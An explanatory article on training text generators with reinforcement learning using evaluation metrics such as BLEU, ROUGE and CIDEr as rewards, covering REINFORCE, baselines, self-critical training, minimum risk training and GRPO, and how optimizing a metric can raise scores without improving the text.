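# Evaluation metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning for text generation

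## Automatic metrics and the reasons for training on them

Text generation systems produce written language, such as translations, headlines and photo captions. Judging their output by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers rely on automatic metrics, which give each output a score. Most metrics compare the output with a reference text that a person (or, in recent work, often another model) wrote for the same input. Since about 2015, researchers have also used these scores to train neural text generators through reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a system by trial and error to increase a number called the reward, in this case the metric's score.

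Training a text generator on a metric usually raises its score on that metric. Whether the text also improves depends on what the generator had learned before this training and on what the metric measures.

### Writing and learning one token at a time

A neural text generator writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes the input and everything written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The program picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when the network produces an end-of-sentence symbol. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is therefore a product with one factor per token, which Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, writes in this form:

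P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "policy" for a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and they call the generator being trained "the policy".

Ordinary training uses a large collection of inputs with reference texts. The network learns to predict each token of a reference text from the input and the correct tokens before it. Training lowers a loss, which is the sum of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. For example, if the reference headline is "police arrest two men after robbery" and the network, given "police arrest", assigns "two" a probability of 0.2, that position adds 1.61 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it would add 0.69. Because the loss changes smoothly with the network's parameters, an optimizer can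 compute which way to adjust each one.

This is next-token training, also known as cross-entropy training, and it improves a model substantially. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a network with random parameters spreads its probability at each step over roughly 10,000 words, the size of its vocabulary, while a well-trained one spreads it over roughly 50. Reinforcement learning commonly starts from a model trained this way.

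### Two complaints about next-token training

Ranzato and colleagues, who worked at Facebook AI Research, wanted to go further because of exposure bias and because of the loss itself.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, when a model continues correct prefixes from the reference texts, and generation, when it continues its own output, which may contain errors. After an error such as "police two", the model must continue from a prefix unlike those in its training data. This makes further errors more likely, so they accumulate along the sentence.

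The objection to next-token training was that it scores each word separately, whereas researchers judge the finished text, for example with BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with the reference. Ordinary optimization cannot train on BLEU directly because the score provides no useful gradient. A small change in the parameters shifts the word probabilities slightly but usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. When a word does change, the score jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the reward.

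An earlier method, Data as Demonstrator, addressed only exposure bias. It sometimes feeds the network its own previous word during training, but the target is still the next word of the reference text, which is no longer the right next word once the model has departed from the reference. Ranzato and colleagues gave the example of the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", training pushes it towards "I took a walk walk", because the fifth word of the reference is "walk". A score for the finished output avoids this problem because one can compute it for whatever the model wrote.

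Their results allow a rough split between the two complaints. On German-to-English translation, next-token training reached 17.74 BLEU, Data as Demonstrator 20.12, and their own method MIXER, which blends next-token training with reinforcement learning on the metric, 20.73. Data as Demonstrator thus achieved most of the gain without any reward for the whole sequence. On headline writing, the ROUGE-2 scores, which count shared word pairs, were 13.01, 12.18 and 16.22 in the same order, so the simpler remedy for exposure bias slightly lowered the score and the reward raised it substantially. Apart from some sample outputs, the paper compares the methods only on automatic metrics, and MIXER was trained on the same metrics used in the comparison.

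### What the string metrics count

BLEU and ROUGE are string metrics, which use fixed formulas to measure the overlap of words or characters between an output and a reference text. Their basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. Learned metrics, by contrast, are neural networks fitted to human judgements.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, published their metric in 2002 for machine translation. Its core is precision: of the n-grams in the output, what share also occurs in a reference? Plain precision has absurd winners. Against the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", an output consisting of "the" seven times over scores 7/7. BLEU therefore caps the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference, which brings this output down to 2/7. The formula takes the capped precisions p₁ to p₄, for runs of one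 to four words, and multiplies their geometric mean by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the output's length c exceeds the reference length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, the output "of the" would score well, because both words and the pair they form occur in many English references. If the reference has sixteen words, the penalty multiplies this output's score by less than a thousandth. The cap and the penalty block the kinds of nonsense their designers had in mind, but an optimizer searching for high scores may find other kinds.

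A summary can fail by leaving things out, so Lin's *ROUGE* measures recall, the share of n-grams in the reference text that also occur in the output. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall R, and dividing by the length of the output gives precision P. ROUGE-L combines them as (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P), where a larger β gives recall more weight.

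Lin's data came from summarization contests in which β was so large that only recall mattered. Adding words to an output never lowers its recall, but the contests limited padding by asking for summaries of set lengths, from about 10 words to about 400. A researcher who uses recall as a reward needs another way to limit padding, and many later papers use the balanced version with β = 1.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr for image captions. It averages an output's similarity to a set of human captions, with less weight on n-grams found in the captions of many images. chrF, a translation metric, combines precision and recall over short character sequences, so "arrested" earns partial credit when the reference has "arrest".

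### One reference text, three headlines

The headline "police arrest two men after robbery" has six words and five pairs of adjacent words. Here are three outputs a generator might produce for it, with their scores.

| Output | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police arrest two men | 4/6 | 3/5 | 4/6 | 0.61 |
| two men police arrest after robbery | 6/6 | 3/5 | 4/6 | 0 |
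| officers detain a pair over the theft | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/6 | 0 |

The short headline is accurate and leaves out only the robbery. The scramble is barely English, yet it beats the short headline on ROUGE-1 and ties with it on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The paraphrase has the same meaning as the reference but scores zero on every metric, as a string of unrelated words would. If ROUGE-1 recall were the reward, training would favour the scramble. Training on any of these scores would give the policy no incentive to move from unrelated words towards the paraphrase. More reference texts would help, but the headline data that Ranzato and colleagues used have only one per article.

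BLEU does rank the short headline above the scramble, because the scramble shares no three-word sequence with the reference. BLEU uses a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues expected such zeros to be extremely rare in a test corpus of reasonable size, but they are common in single sentences, and a reward has to score single outputs. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which brought BLEU back as a reward for large language models, smooths the counts to avoid zeros.

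Lin knew that ROUGE-2 can miss differences in word order. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But ROUGE-L also produces ties, since it gives "the gunman police killed" the same 0.5 as "the gunman kill police".

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed how much an 18-token machine translation could change without lowering its BLEU score. BLEU depends on word order only through matching n-grams, so one can cut the sentence wherever two neighbouring words match no reference pair and reorder the pieces without lowering the score. That sentence has at least 40,320 such orderings. One can also replace words that match nothing in the reference with any others, such as "when" and "taken"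 with "black" and "helicopters", without lowering the score. Translations closer to the reference allow fewer of these changes, so better systems leave less room for them.

### Evidence from comparing systems

The designers could tolerate these faults because they had built the metrics for a different purpose. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU so that developers could quickly tell whether a day's changes to a translation system had helped. They tested it on Chinese-to-English translations from three commercial systems and two people. BLEU scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and at 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. But these correlations rest on only five data points, and the large gap between the human translators and the machines made a high correlation easier to get.

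"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" states that the metric needs to match human judgement only on average over a corpus. A system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia" loses points unfairly, but so does any other system that writes the same phrase, so the unfairness tends to cancel out when systems are compared.

Lin validated ROUGE in a similar way, by correlating the average ROUGE scores of whole systems with their average human scores. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, the correlation for ROUGE-2 was 0.84 on the 2001 contest data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. For 100-word summaries of several documents at once, the correlation for ROUGE-L was only 0.49 to 0.65. The human scores measured how much of a reference summary's content the output covered, so even a perfect correlation with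 them would not show whether ROUGE can detect bad grammar or false statements added by the output.

Vedantam and colleagues came closer to testing single outputs. They asked people which caption in each of 4,400 pairs was more similar to a human-written one, and counted how often CIDEr gave that caption the higher score. They deliberately asked about similarity rather than quality, noting that the caption most like a typical human one is often not the one people judge best.

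None of these studies tested whether a metric remains reliable when a system is trained to raise it. Training also averages over many outputs, which largely cancels random errors in the score but not systematic ones. If a metric overrates some kind of output, training pushes the policy to produce it more often, even if the same error affected all systems equally in a comparison. The original correlations do not rule this out, because they describe the outputs of systems that existed when the metric was new and had not been trained to raise it.

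Even between systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgment depends on which systems are compared. Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven Arabic-to-English entries in a 2005 evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. With that entry included, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in human ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved, compared with 87% without it. English speakers had produced that entry by selecting and editing machine output. The other six came from automatic systems of a single type, most of which had a few internal weights tuned on BLEU, so mild tuning had not destroyed the correlation among similar systems. The researchers concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and suggested that BLEU may be valid only for comparing sufficiently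 similar systems. A policy that has moved only slightly from its starting model would meet that condition, but one that has moved far might not.

In Ranzato and colleagues' headline-generation experiments, training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80, although both metrics count overlap with the same reference headline. Training on BLEU raised both, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. The paper takes these results to show that it is important to optimize the metric used at test time, but they are at least as good a reason to doubt that a gain on one metric is a gain in quality.

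More recent evidence is more favorable to BLEU as a measure of the quality of single outputs. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references, BLEU agreed with the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, neural networks trained to predict human preferences, scored a few points higher, while always picking the longer answer scored 65.1%. No one had optimized the answers against those references, so the result may not hold for answers from a policy in training.

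### Three meanings of distribution shift

Researchers use the phrase "distribution shift" for three problems in this field. Exposure bias is a shift in the prefixes the generator continues, from correct text during training to its own output during use. Covariate shift is a change in the texts a metric scores, away from those used to fit or validate it. Policy drift is the movement of the generator's probabilities away from those of the starting model.

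Each of these problems can occur without the others. A metric validated on news headlines faces covariate shift when it is applied to medical summaries, even if no model has changed. A policy trained only on English headlines may drift until it forgets how to write French, while the metric still scores its headlines accurately.

Researchers began training models on their own outputs to fix exposure bias, and this does train a model to continue its own prefixes. It can also move the policy away from the starting model (policy drift), because it makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The changed policy may then write texts unlike any on which people checked the metric (covariate shift). One example is "Two men police arrest after robbery". A summarization contest is unlikely to have included a system that wrote that way, yet the sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-1 recall score.

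## How a metric score becomes a training signal

A metric scores a finished text, but training requires a direction in which to adjust each of the network's parameters. Policy-gradient methods treat each text's score as fixed and adjust the parameters to change how likely the policy is to write that text.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, illustrate expected reward with a policy that can produce only three translations of a sentence. The translations score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, and the policy produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its expected reward, the average score weighted by probability, is 0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises the expected reward to 0.83 without changing the translations or their scores. The expected reward changes smoothly with the probabilities, so an optimizer can follow its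 gradient, which it cannot do with BLEU itself.

### The policy gradient

For a given input, let P(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y, and r(y) the reward for y. The expected reward J is a sum over every possible output:

J = Σ P(y) r(y)

The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. The metric's formula does not contain the network's parameters, so only P(y) changes:

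∇J = Σ r(y) ∇P(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of ten words. But a rule of calculus turns the sum into an average that one can estimate from samples. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P(y) = ∇P(y) / P(y), so ∇P(y) equals P(y) ∇log P(y), and

∇J = Σ P(y) r(y) ∇log P(y)

The right-hand side is the average of r(y) ∇log P(y) over texts drawn from the policy. To estimate it, a program samples a text from the policy, scores it with the metric, and multiplies the gradient of the text's log-probability by the score. Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The reward only multiplies the gradient, so it can come from any procedure that returns a number, including BLEU.

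The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the computation closely resembles next-token training. But the policy trains on text it generated instead of the reference text, and the reward determines how strongly each text affects the update.

The policy's last layer computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the policy gives "two" a probability of 0.2 and writes "police arrest two men". This output has a BLEU score of 0.61 against the reference "police arrest two men after robbery". For the token "two", REINFORCE raises the raw score by 0.61 × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.49, before scaling by the learning rate. It lowers the raw score of every other token by 0.61 times that token's probability, for a total decrease of about 0.49.

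The metric scores only the finished text, so every token in the output gets the same multiplier. A good word in a poor sentence is therefore treated the same as the bad words around it. Averaging over many samples corrects this, because good words appear in high-scoring sentences more often than bad ones do, but the individual updates are very noisy.

### Subtracting a baseline

BLEU and ROUGE are never negative, so when the raw score multiplies the update, every sampled text becomes more likely unless its score is zero. High-scoring texts end up more likely than others only because their updates are larger. Updates from later samples then have to cancel most of each increase.

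In a simple example, a policy writes one of two headlines with equal probability, A with a reward of 0.6 and B with a reward of 0.5. A single parameter, the difference between the headlines' raw scores (logits), determines how often it picks A. The gradient of the sampled headline's log-probability with respect to that parameter is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Each update is the reward times this gradient, so sampling A gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and sampling B gives 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The average update, 0.025, correctly favours A, but each individual update is at least ten times as large in magnitude, and the half that come from sampling B point the wrong way.

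If we subtract a baseline of 0.55 from both rewards, sampling A gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and sampling B gives (−0.05) × (−0.5) = 0.025. The average is unchanged, but the noise is gone. In a real policy, which has a vast number of possible outputs, a baseline removes only part of the noise.

The average stays the same for any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled text. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof. Subtracting b changes the expected gradient by the average of b ∇log P(y), which is

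Σ P(y) b ∇log P(y) = b Σ ∇P(y) = b ∇ Σ P(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods that follow differ mainly in how they choose the baseline and how many texts they sample for each input.

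### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues reported that they could never get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time on their text generation tasks. They attributed this to starting with random parameters, because the network then generates random words, nearly all of which score close to zero, leaving almost nothing to reinforce.

MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) begins with ordinary next-token training, then introduces the reward gradually, starting from the end of the sentence. In the first mixed stage, the policy still learns all but the last two or three tokens from the reference text. It generates those last tokens itself, the metric scores the result, and REINFORCE uses the score to update the policy. After a number of passes through the data, the policy takes over another two or three tokens, and this continues until it writes the whole sentence and learns only from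 the reward. In the early mixed stages, the policy therefore has to explore only a few words that follow a correct prefix.

For the baseline, the researchers fitted a small linear model that predicts the final reward from the network's internal state at each step. They prevented feedback between the two by not using the linear model's errors to update the network.

"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" also tests End-to-End BackProp, which avoids random sampling. This method feeds the network a weighted blend of the k most likely previous words, so the computation stays differentiable and ordinary gradients can pass through it. It still trains the network to predict the next word of the reference text.

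| Task | Metric | Next-token training | End-to-End BackProp | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (headlines) | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| German-to-English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning | BLEU | 27.8 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

All these systems generated text greedily, choosing the most likely word at each step. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps several partial sentences and picks the best at the end. On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy generation beat the other methods even when they used beam search. It was also at least ten times faster than a model trained on next-token prediction using a beam of ten.

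MIXER changes several things at once, so these scores do not show which change mattered. Ranzato and colleagues believed the gradual schedule was important on all three tasks. They noted that mixing the two losses without it was also not enough for a randomly initialized model to start learning. Neither failure shows what plain REINFORCE would do starting from a trained model, which Rennie and colleagues tested a year later.

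### Self-critical training

Rennie and colleagues, most of them then at IBM, dropped the linear model that predicts the reward. For each image, their policy writes one caption by random sampling and another greedily, as it would in use. The greedy caption's score is the baseline:

advantage = r(sampled caption) − r(greedy caption)

If the sampled caption scores 1.2 on CIDEr and the greedy one scores 1.0, every word of the sampled caption gets an advantage of 0.2. If the sampled caption scores 0.7 instead, the advantage is −0.3. The greedy caption changes as the policy learns, but it does not depend on which caption the policy sampled, so the proof above still applies. The method requires one extra pass through the network but no second model to train.

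The researchers compared it with two simpler versions of REINFORCE on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. Every run started from a network that already had some next-token training, and none of the runs in the table below used MIXER's gradual schedule.

| Training of the same attention network | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Next-token training only (best of four runs) | 97.9 |
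| REINFORCE, no baseline (mean of four runs) | 110.4 |
| REINFORCE, learned baseline (mean of four runs) | 113.2 |
| Self-critical training (mean of four runs) | 113.8 |

Plain REINFORCE gained 12.5 points, so a trained starting model was enough to make it work on this task. When the researchers did try the schedule, turning it off made training faster and gave equal or better results. The learned baseline added 2.8 points and the greedy baseline another 0.6, a small margin given the spread of 0.2 to 0.3 across runs.

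The starting score of 97.9 is slightly low because Rennie and colleagues stopped this network's next-token training early to leave it more room to explore. Self-critical training raised a similar network, whose next-token training was not stopped early, from 99.0 to 111.3, so the low starting score probably explains little of the gain. On the official MSCOCO test server, an ensemble of four self-critical networks scored 114.7, against a previous best of 104.9.

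They measured gradient noise and found that the greedy baseline gave noisier gradients than the learned one during the first pass through the data, since most random samples scored well below the greedy caption. Later in training, the greedy baseline gave less noisy gradients than the learned one. They also tried to assign credit word by word, by scoring the caption that the policy would produce if it finished greedily from each point. This brought no significant gain on MSCOCO.

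The choice of metric had a larger effect than the choice of baseline. In a simpler network without attention, training on CIDEr raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3 and also raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, a metric that gives credit for matching stems and synonyms. Training on METEOR, with the same algorithm, starting model and data, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered the other three scores, including CIDEr to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3.

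### Minimum risk training

Shen and colleagues took a method from older statistical translation systems and applied it to neural ones. The method minimizes risk, which is the expected loss. The loss is the negative of a sentence's BLEU score, so lowering the risk is the same as raising the expected reward. The method differs from REINFORCE in how it handles the sum over all possible translations.

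For each source sentence, the policy samples up to 100 translations. The program removes duplicates and adds the reference text, which gives a set S. It then treats S as if it contained every possible translation, and gives each member a new probability Q:

Q(y) = P(y)^α / (sum of P(y′)^α over all y′ in S)

Training raises the average reward under Q. Because S is small, the program can compute this average and its gradient exactly. The gradient works out as

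α × Σ Q(y) (r(y) − r̄) ∇log P(y)

where the sum runs over S and r̄ is the average reward in S under Q. Minimum risk training thus has a baseline built into it, although the original paper does not present it that way. Each translation competes with the others in its own sample.

The exponent α controls how much the policy's probabilities affect each translation's weight under Q. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.005. At that value, a translation a thousand times as probable as another gets only about 3.5% more weight. On Chinese-to-English validation data, a value of 0.1 sharply lowered BLEU, and 0.0001 also did worse than 0.005.

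With the chosen setting, BLEU rose on all the Chinese-to-English test sets, by as much as 7.2 points (from 33.73 to 40.93). It rose much less for English-to-French (from 29.88 to 31.30) and English-to-German (from 16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggested that this was because the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence, while the French and German data had one, and because Chinese differs more from English than French and German do. They did not run a test that would separate the two explanations.

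Minimum risk training treats a sample as the whole space of outputs, and as a result it does not, in general, maximize the expected reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Their counterexample is a policy with one parameter, θ, between 0 and 0.5, and three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
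|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

Raising θ makes the best output more likely, but it also makes the worst one, b, more likely at an increasing rate. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which peaks at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training with samples of two outputs and α = 1 instead converges to about θ = 0.295 from any starting value above zero. Under Q, a pair of outputs with very unequal probabilities has less influence on the gradient. The comparison between b, which is rare, and c, which is common, therefore has too little influence, and training leaves b more likely than it should be.

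The counterexample answers the mathematical question, but the loss in it is tiny, with an expected reward of 0.5605 where training settles and 0.5625 at the peak. The example also uses α = 1. With α = 0.005, as in the translation experiments, the two outputs in any pair have almost equal weights, and the settling point in this example moves back to almost exactly 0.25.

Larger samples introduce another bias, because removing duplicates gives a translation sampled thirty times about the same weight as one sampled once. Choshen and colleagues pointed out that the extra weight on improbable outputs might speed up learning. So the proof shows that minimum risk training lacks the guarantee that REINFORCE has, but not that it works worse in practice. The same paper also has experiments on whether the reward itself produced the gains that researchers reported for either method.

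### Scoring one sentence at a time

All these methods need a reward for each output. A single BLEU score for a whole batch would give good and bad translations equal credit. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) makes this point and describes a program that computes BLEU separately for each output on the GPU that trains the network. For 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each, the program took 0.019 seconds, compared with 0.764 seconds for a standard implementation on a CPU.

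BLEU is a poor measure of a single sentence. Corpus BLEU adds up the matching n-grams of all sentences before it computes any precision, and it applies the brevity penalty to the total length. A sentence with no matching four-word sequence therefore barely lowers the corpus score, and a long sentence can make up for a short one. Sentence-level BLEU gives zero to a sentence with no such match and applies the full brevity penalty to a short one.

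Smoothing removes the zeros, but the choice of smoothing method is arbitrary. The scrambled headline "two men police arrest after robbery" matches all six words of its reference and three of the five word pairs, but no run of three or more words. Replacing its zero counts with 0.1 gives a BLEU score of 0.15. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for runs of two or more words gives 0.43. That difference may be tolerable when reporting a system's average quality, but when BLEU is the reward, it changes how strongly the policy learns to write scrambled headlines.

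Shen and colleagues saw a related mismatch when they trained on other metrics. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, so lower is better. Training on sentence-level TER lowered corpus TER from 60.85 to 53.83, but training on smoothed sentence-level BLEU lowered it slightly more, to 53.48. They suspected that the cause was the difference between sentence-level and corpus-level scores. If so, the sentence-level version of a corpus metric may not be the best reward for improving that metric.

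Google's 2016 neural translation system replaced sentence BLEU with a score called GLEU, which counts the runs of one to four tokens that match between the output and the reference. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of runs in the output, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number of runs in the reference. GLEU is the smaller of the two. Padding an output lowers its precision and cutting it short lowers its recall, so GLEU needs no separate brevity penalty. Because GLEU pools runs of all lengths before dividing, the lack of a four-token match doesn't by itself reduce the score to zero, as it can with sentence BLEU.

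The six-word reference headline contains 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 runs. "Police arrest two men" has ten, all of which match, so its precision is 1 and its GLEU is 10/18, or 0.56. The scramble has eighteen runs and nine matches, so it scores 0.50. GLEU correctly ranks the short headline above the scramble, but only narrowly. It also gives partial credit to "police", "police arrest" and "police arrest two", which score 0.06, 0.17 and 0.33, while unsmoothed BLEU gives all three zero. The paraphrase "officers detain a pair over the theft" scores zero under GLEU too, because GLEU, like BLEU, counts matching runs of words.

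Google trained its translation system on next-token prediction until it stopped improving, then on expected GLEU combined with a small amount of next-token prediction. The baseline was the mean reward of 15 translations sampled for the same sentence. Average test BLEU over eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English-to-French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English-to-German.

Researchers in grammar correction use a different metric, also called GLEU, which compares the output with both the uncorrected sentence and the references. Its scores are unrelated to those of Google's GLEU.

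### Group relative policy optimization

The method most researchers now use to train large language models on rewards came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs less memory. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses its predictions as the baseline. For a large language model, the critic can be as big as the policy. GRPO drops the critic and samples several outputs for each prompt instead.

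For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four headlines for one article have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.35. The differences from the mean are −0.15, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.15.

| Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
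|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.15 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.67 |

Every token of the fourth headline gets an advantage of 1.67, and the other three headlines become less likely. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the advantages depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing the squared differences by three instead of four, as statisticians often do for small samples, gives a standard deviation of 0.17 and reduces the largest advantage to 1.44.

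Including an output's own reward in the group mean shrinks the average update but doesn't change its direction, even though a baseline is not supposed to depend on the sampled text. In a group of G outputs, each reward's distance from the group mean is (G − 1)/G times its distance from the mean of the other rewards, which is a valid baseline. For example, the reward of 0.6 is 0.25 above the mean of its group of four, which is three quarters of its distance from the mean of the other three rewards. The average update for a group of four is therefore a quarter smaller than it would be with the mean of the other rewards as the baseline.

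Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because each prompt has its own divisor. Rewards of 0.335, 0.345, 0.345 and 0.375 would produce the same advantages as the four headlines above, although the differences between these rewards are only a tenth as large. With BLEU or ROUGE as the reward, differences of that size may come from a single word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, and if four in eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. Prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail therefore get extra weight. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

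GRPO also takes several optimization steps on one batch of outputs, which saves the cost of sampling new ones each time. After the first step, those outputs come from a slightly outdated policy. The method corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. In full, each token contributes

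min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds the ratio within the given limits. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token whose probability started at 0.20 stops gaining from these outputs once it reaches 0.24. With a negative advantage, the push downwards stops at 0.16. At the first step the ratio is 1, and its gradient is simply ∇log P for that token, so the update is REINFORCE with the group-based advantage. The full objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the starting model.

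The standard objective, which *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) writes out in full, averages these contributions over the tokens of each output before it averages over the group. A bad output of 10 tokens with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.1 per token, while one of 100 tokens gets −0.01. Long bad outputs are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, which can make outputs grow longer. Dr. GRPO corrects this bias too.

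Most of GRPO, apart from the clipping and the division by the standard deviation, was familiar by 2016. Google's translation system already used the mean reward of several samples for the same input as its baseline. Self-critical training also compared the policy with itself, but used one greedy output instead of a group. GRPO also closely resembles minimum risk training, although their formulas look different. When α is near zero, Q gives every output in the sample almost the same weight, and the gradient becomes a sum of (reward − mean reward) × ∇log P(y), which is GRPO's first step without the division.

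The starting model has changed the most. Ranzato and colleagues trained a headline-generation model with 128 hidden units on about 180,000 headlines. Chang and colleagues applied GRPO, with BLEU as the reward, to language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on enormous amounts of text.

GRPO is also limited, like REINFORCE and self-critical training, in that the policy learns only from texts it generates. Minimum risk training partly avoids this by adding the reference text to each sample. In GRPO, an output's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group. If the policy had not written the headline that scored 0.6, the other three would have had a mean of 0.27. The two that scored 0.3 would have had advantages of 0.71 instead of −0.33, so training would have made them more likely instead of less likely.

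## How much of the gain comes from the reward

A policy learns only from its own outputs, so it cannot learn to prefer a token it never tries. If the best next token has a probability of 0.001, and training samples one token at that point on each of 30 passes through the data, the policy has about a 3% chance of ever trying the best one, however highly the metric would score it. A trained text generator does little exploration (searching for better outputs) because next-token training has already concentrated most of its probability on a few tokens.

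When the score rises during training, the metric used as the reward may not be the cause. In 2019, Choshen and colleagues replaced a BLEU reward with a constant one and got almost the same improvement. Researchers have disputed how far that result extends, first for translation systems and more recently for large language models.

### The peakiness effect

If a policy gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.2, and both earn a reward of 1, the reward carries no information about which token is better. Under REINFORCE, sampling A raises A's raw score by 0.2 and lowers B's by 0.2, before scaling by the learning rate. Sampling B raises B's raw score by 0.8 and lowers A's by 0.8. The average change is therefore zero (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), but four steps in five favour A. If training visits this point only three times, the chance that it samples A every time is slightly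 more than half, and in that case no larger update from sampling B offsets the increases in A's score.

Choshen and colleagues called the resulting concentration of probability the peakiness effect. They measured it partly by entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. They took 10,000 next-token distributions from a trained translation model and applied one REINFORCE step to each, with a constant reward of 1. The average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

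Rewards that carry no information do not always lower a policy's entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed small training steps with random rewards. For a policy with two options, entropy falls on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and rises if the probability is higher. A constant reward has no effect if an equal baseline is subtracted, because every advantage is then zero.

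### The right token in third place

Choshen and colleagues tested how far REINFORCE can move a better token up the ranking by simulating a policy that picks a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715. Its starting probabilities came from a real translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. This is easier than real training, where the reward is noisy and arrives only at the end of a sentence. The researchers also used a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual rate for translation models, because smaller rates brought no improvement.

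REINFORCE made the target token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most likely. Targets that started below fourth place gained almost no probability in a million steps, roughly the length the researchers estimated for a real training run. Minimum risk training also succeeded when the target started second, but struggled when it started third.

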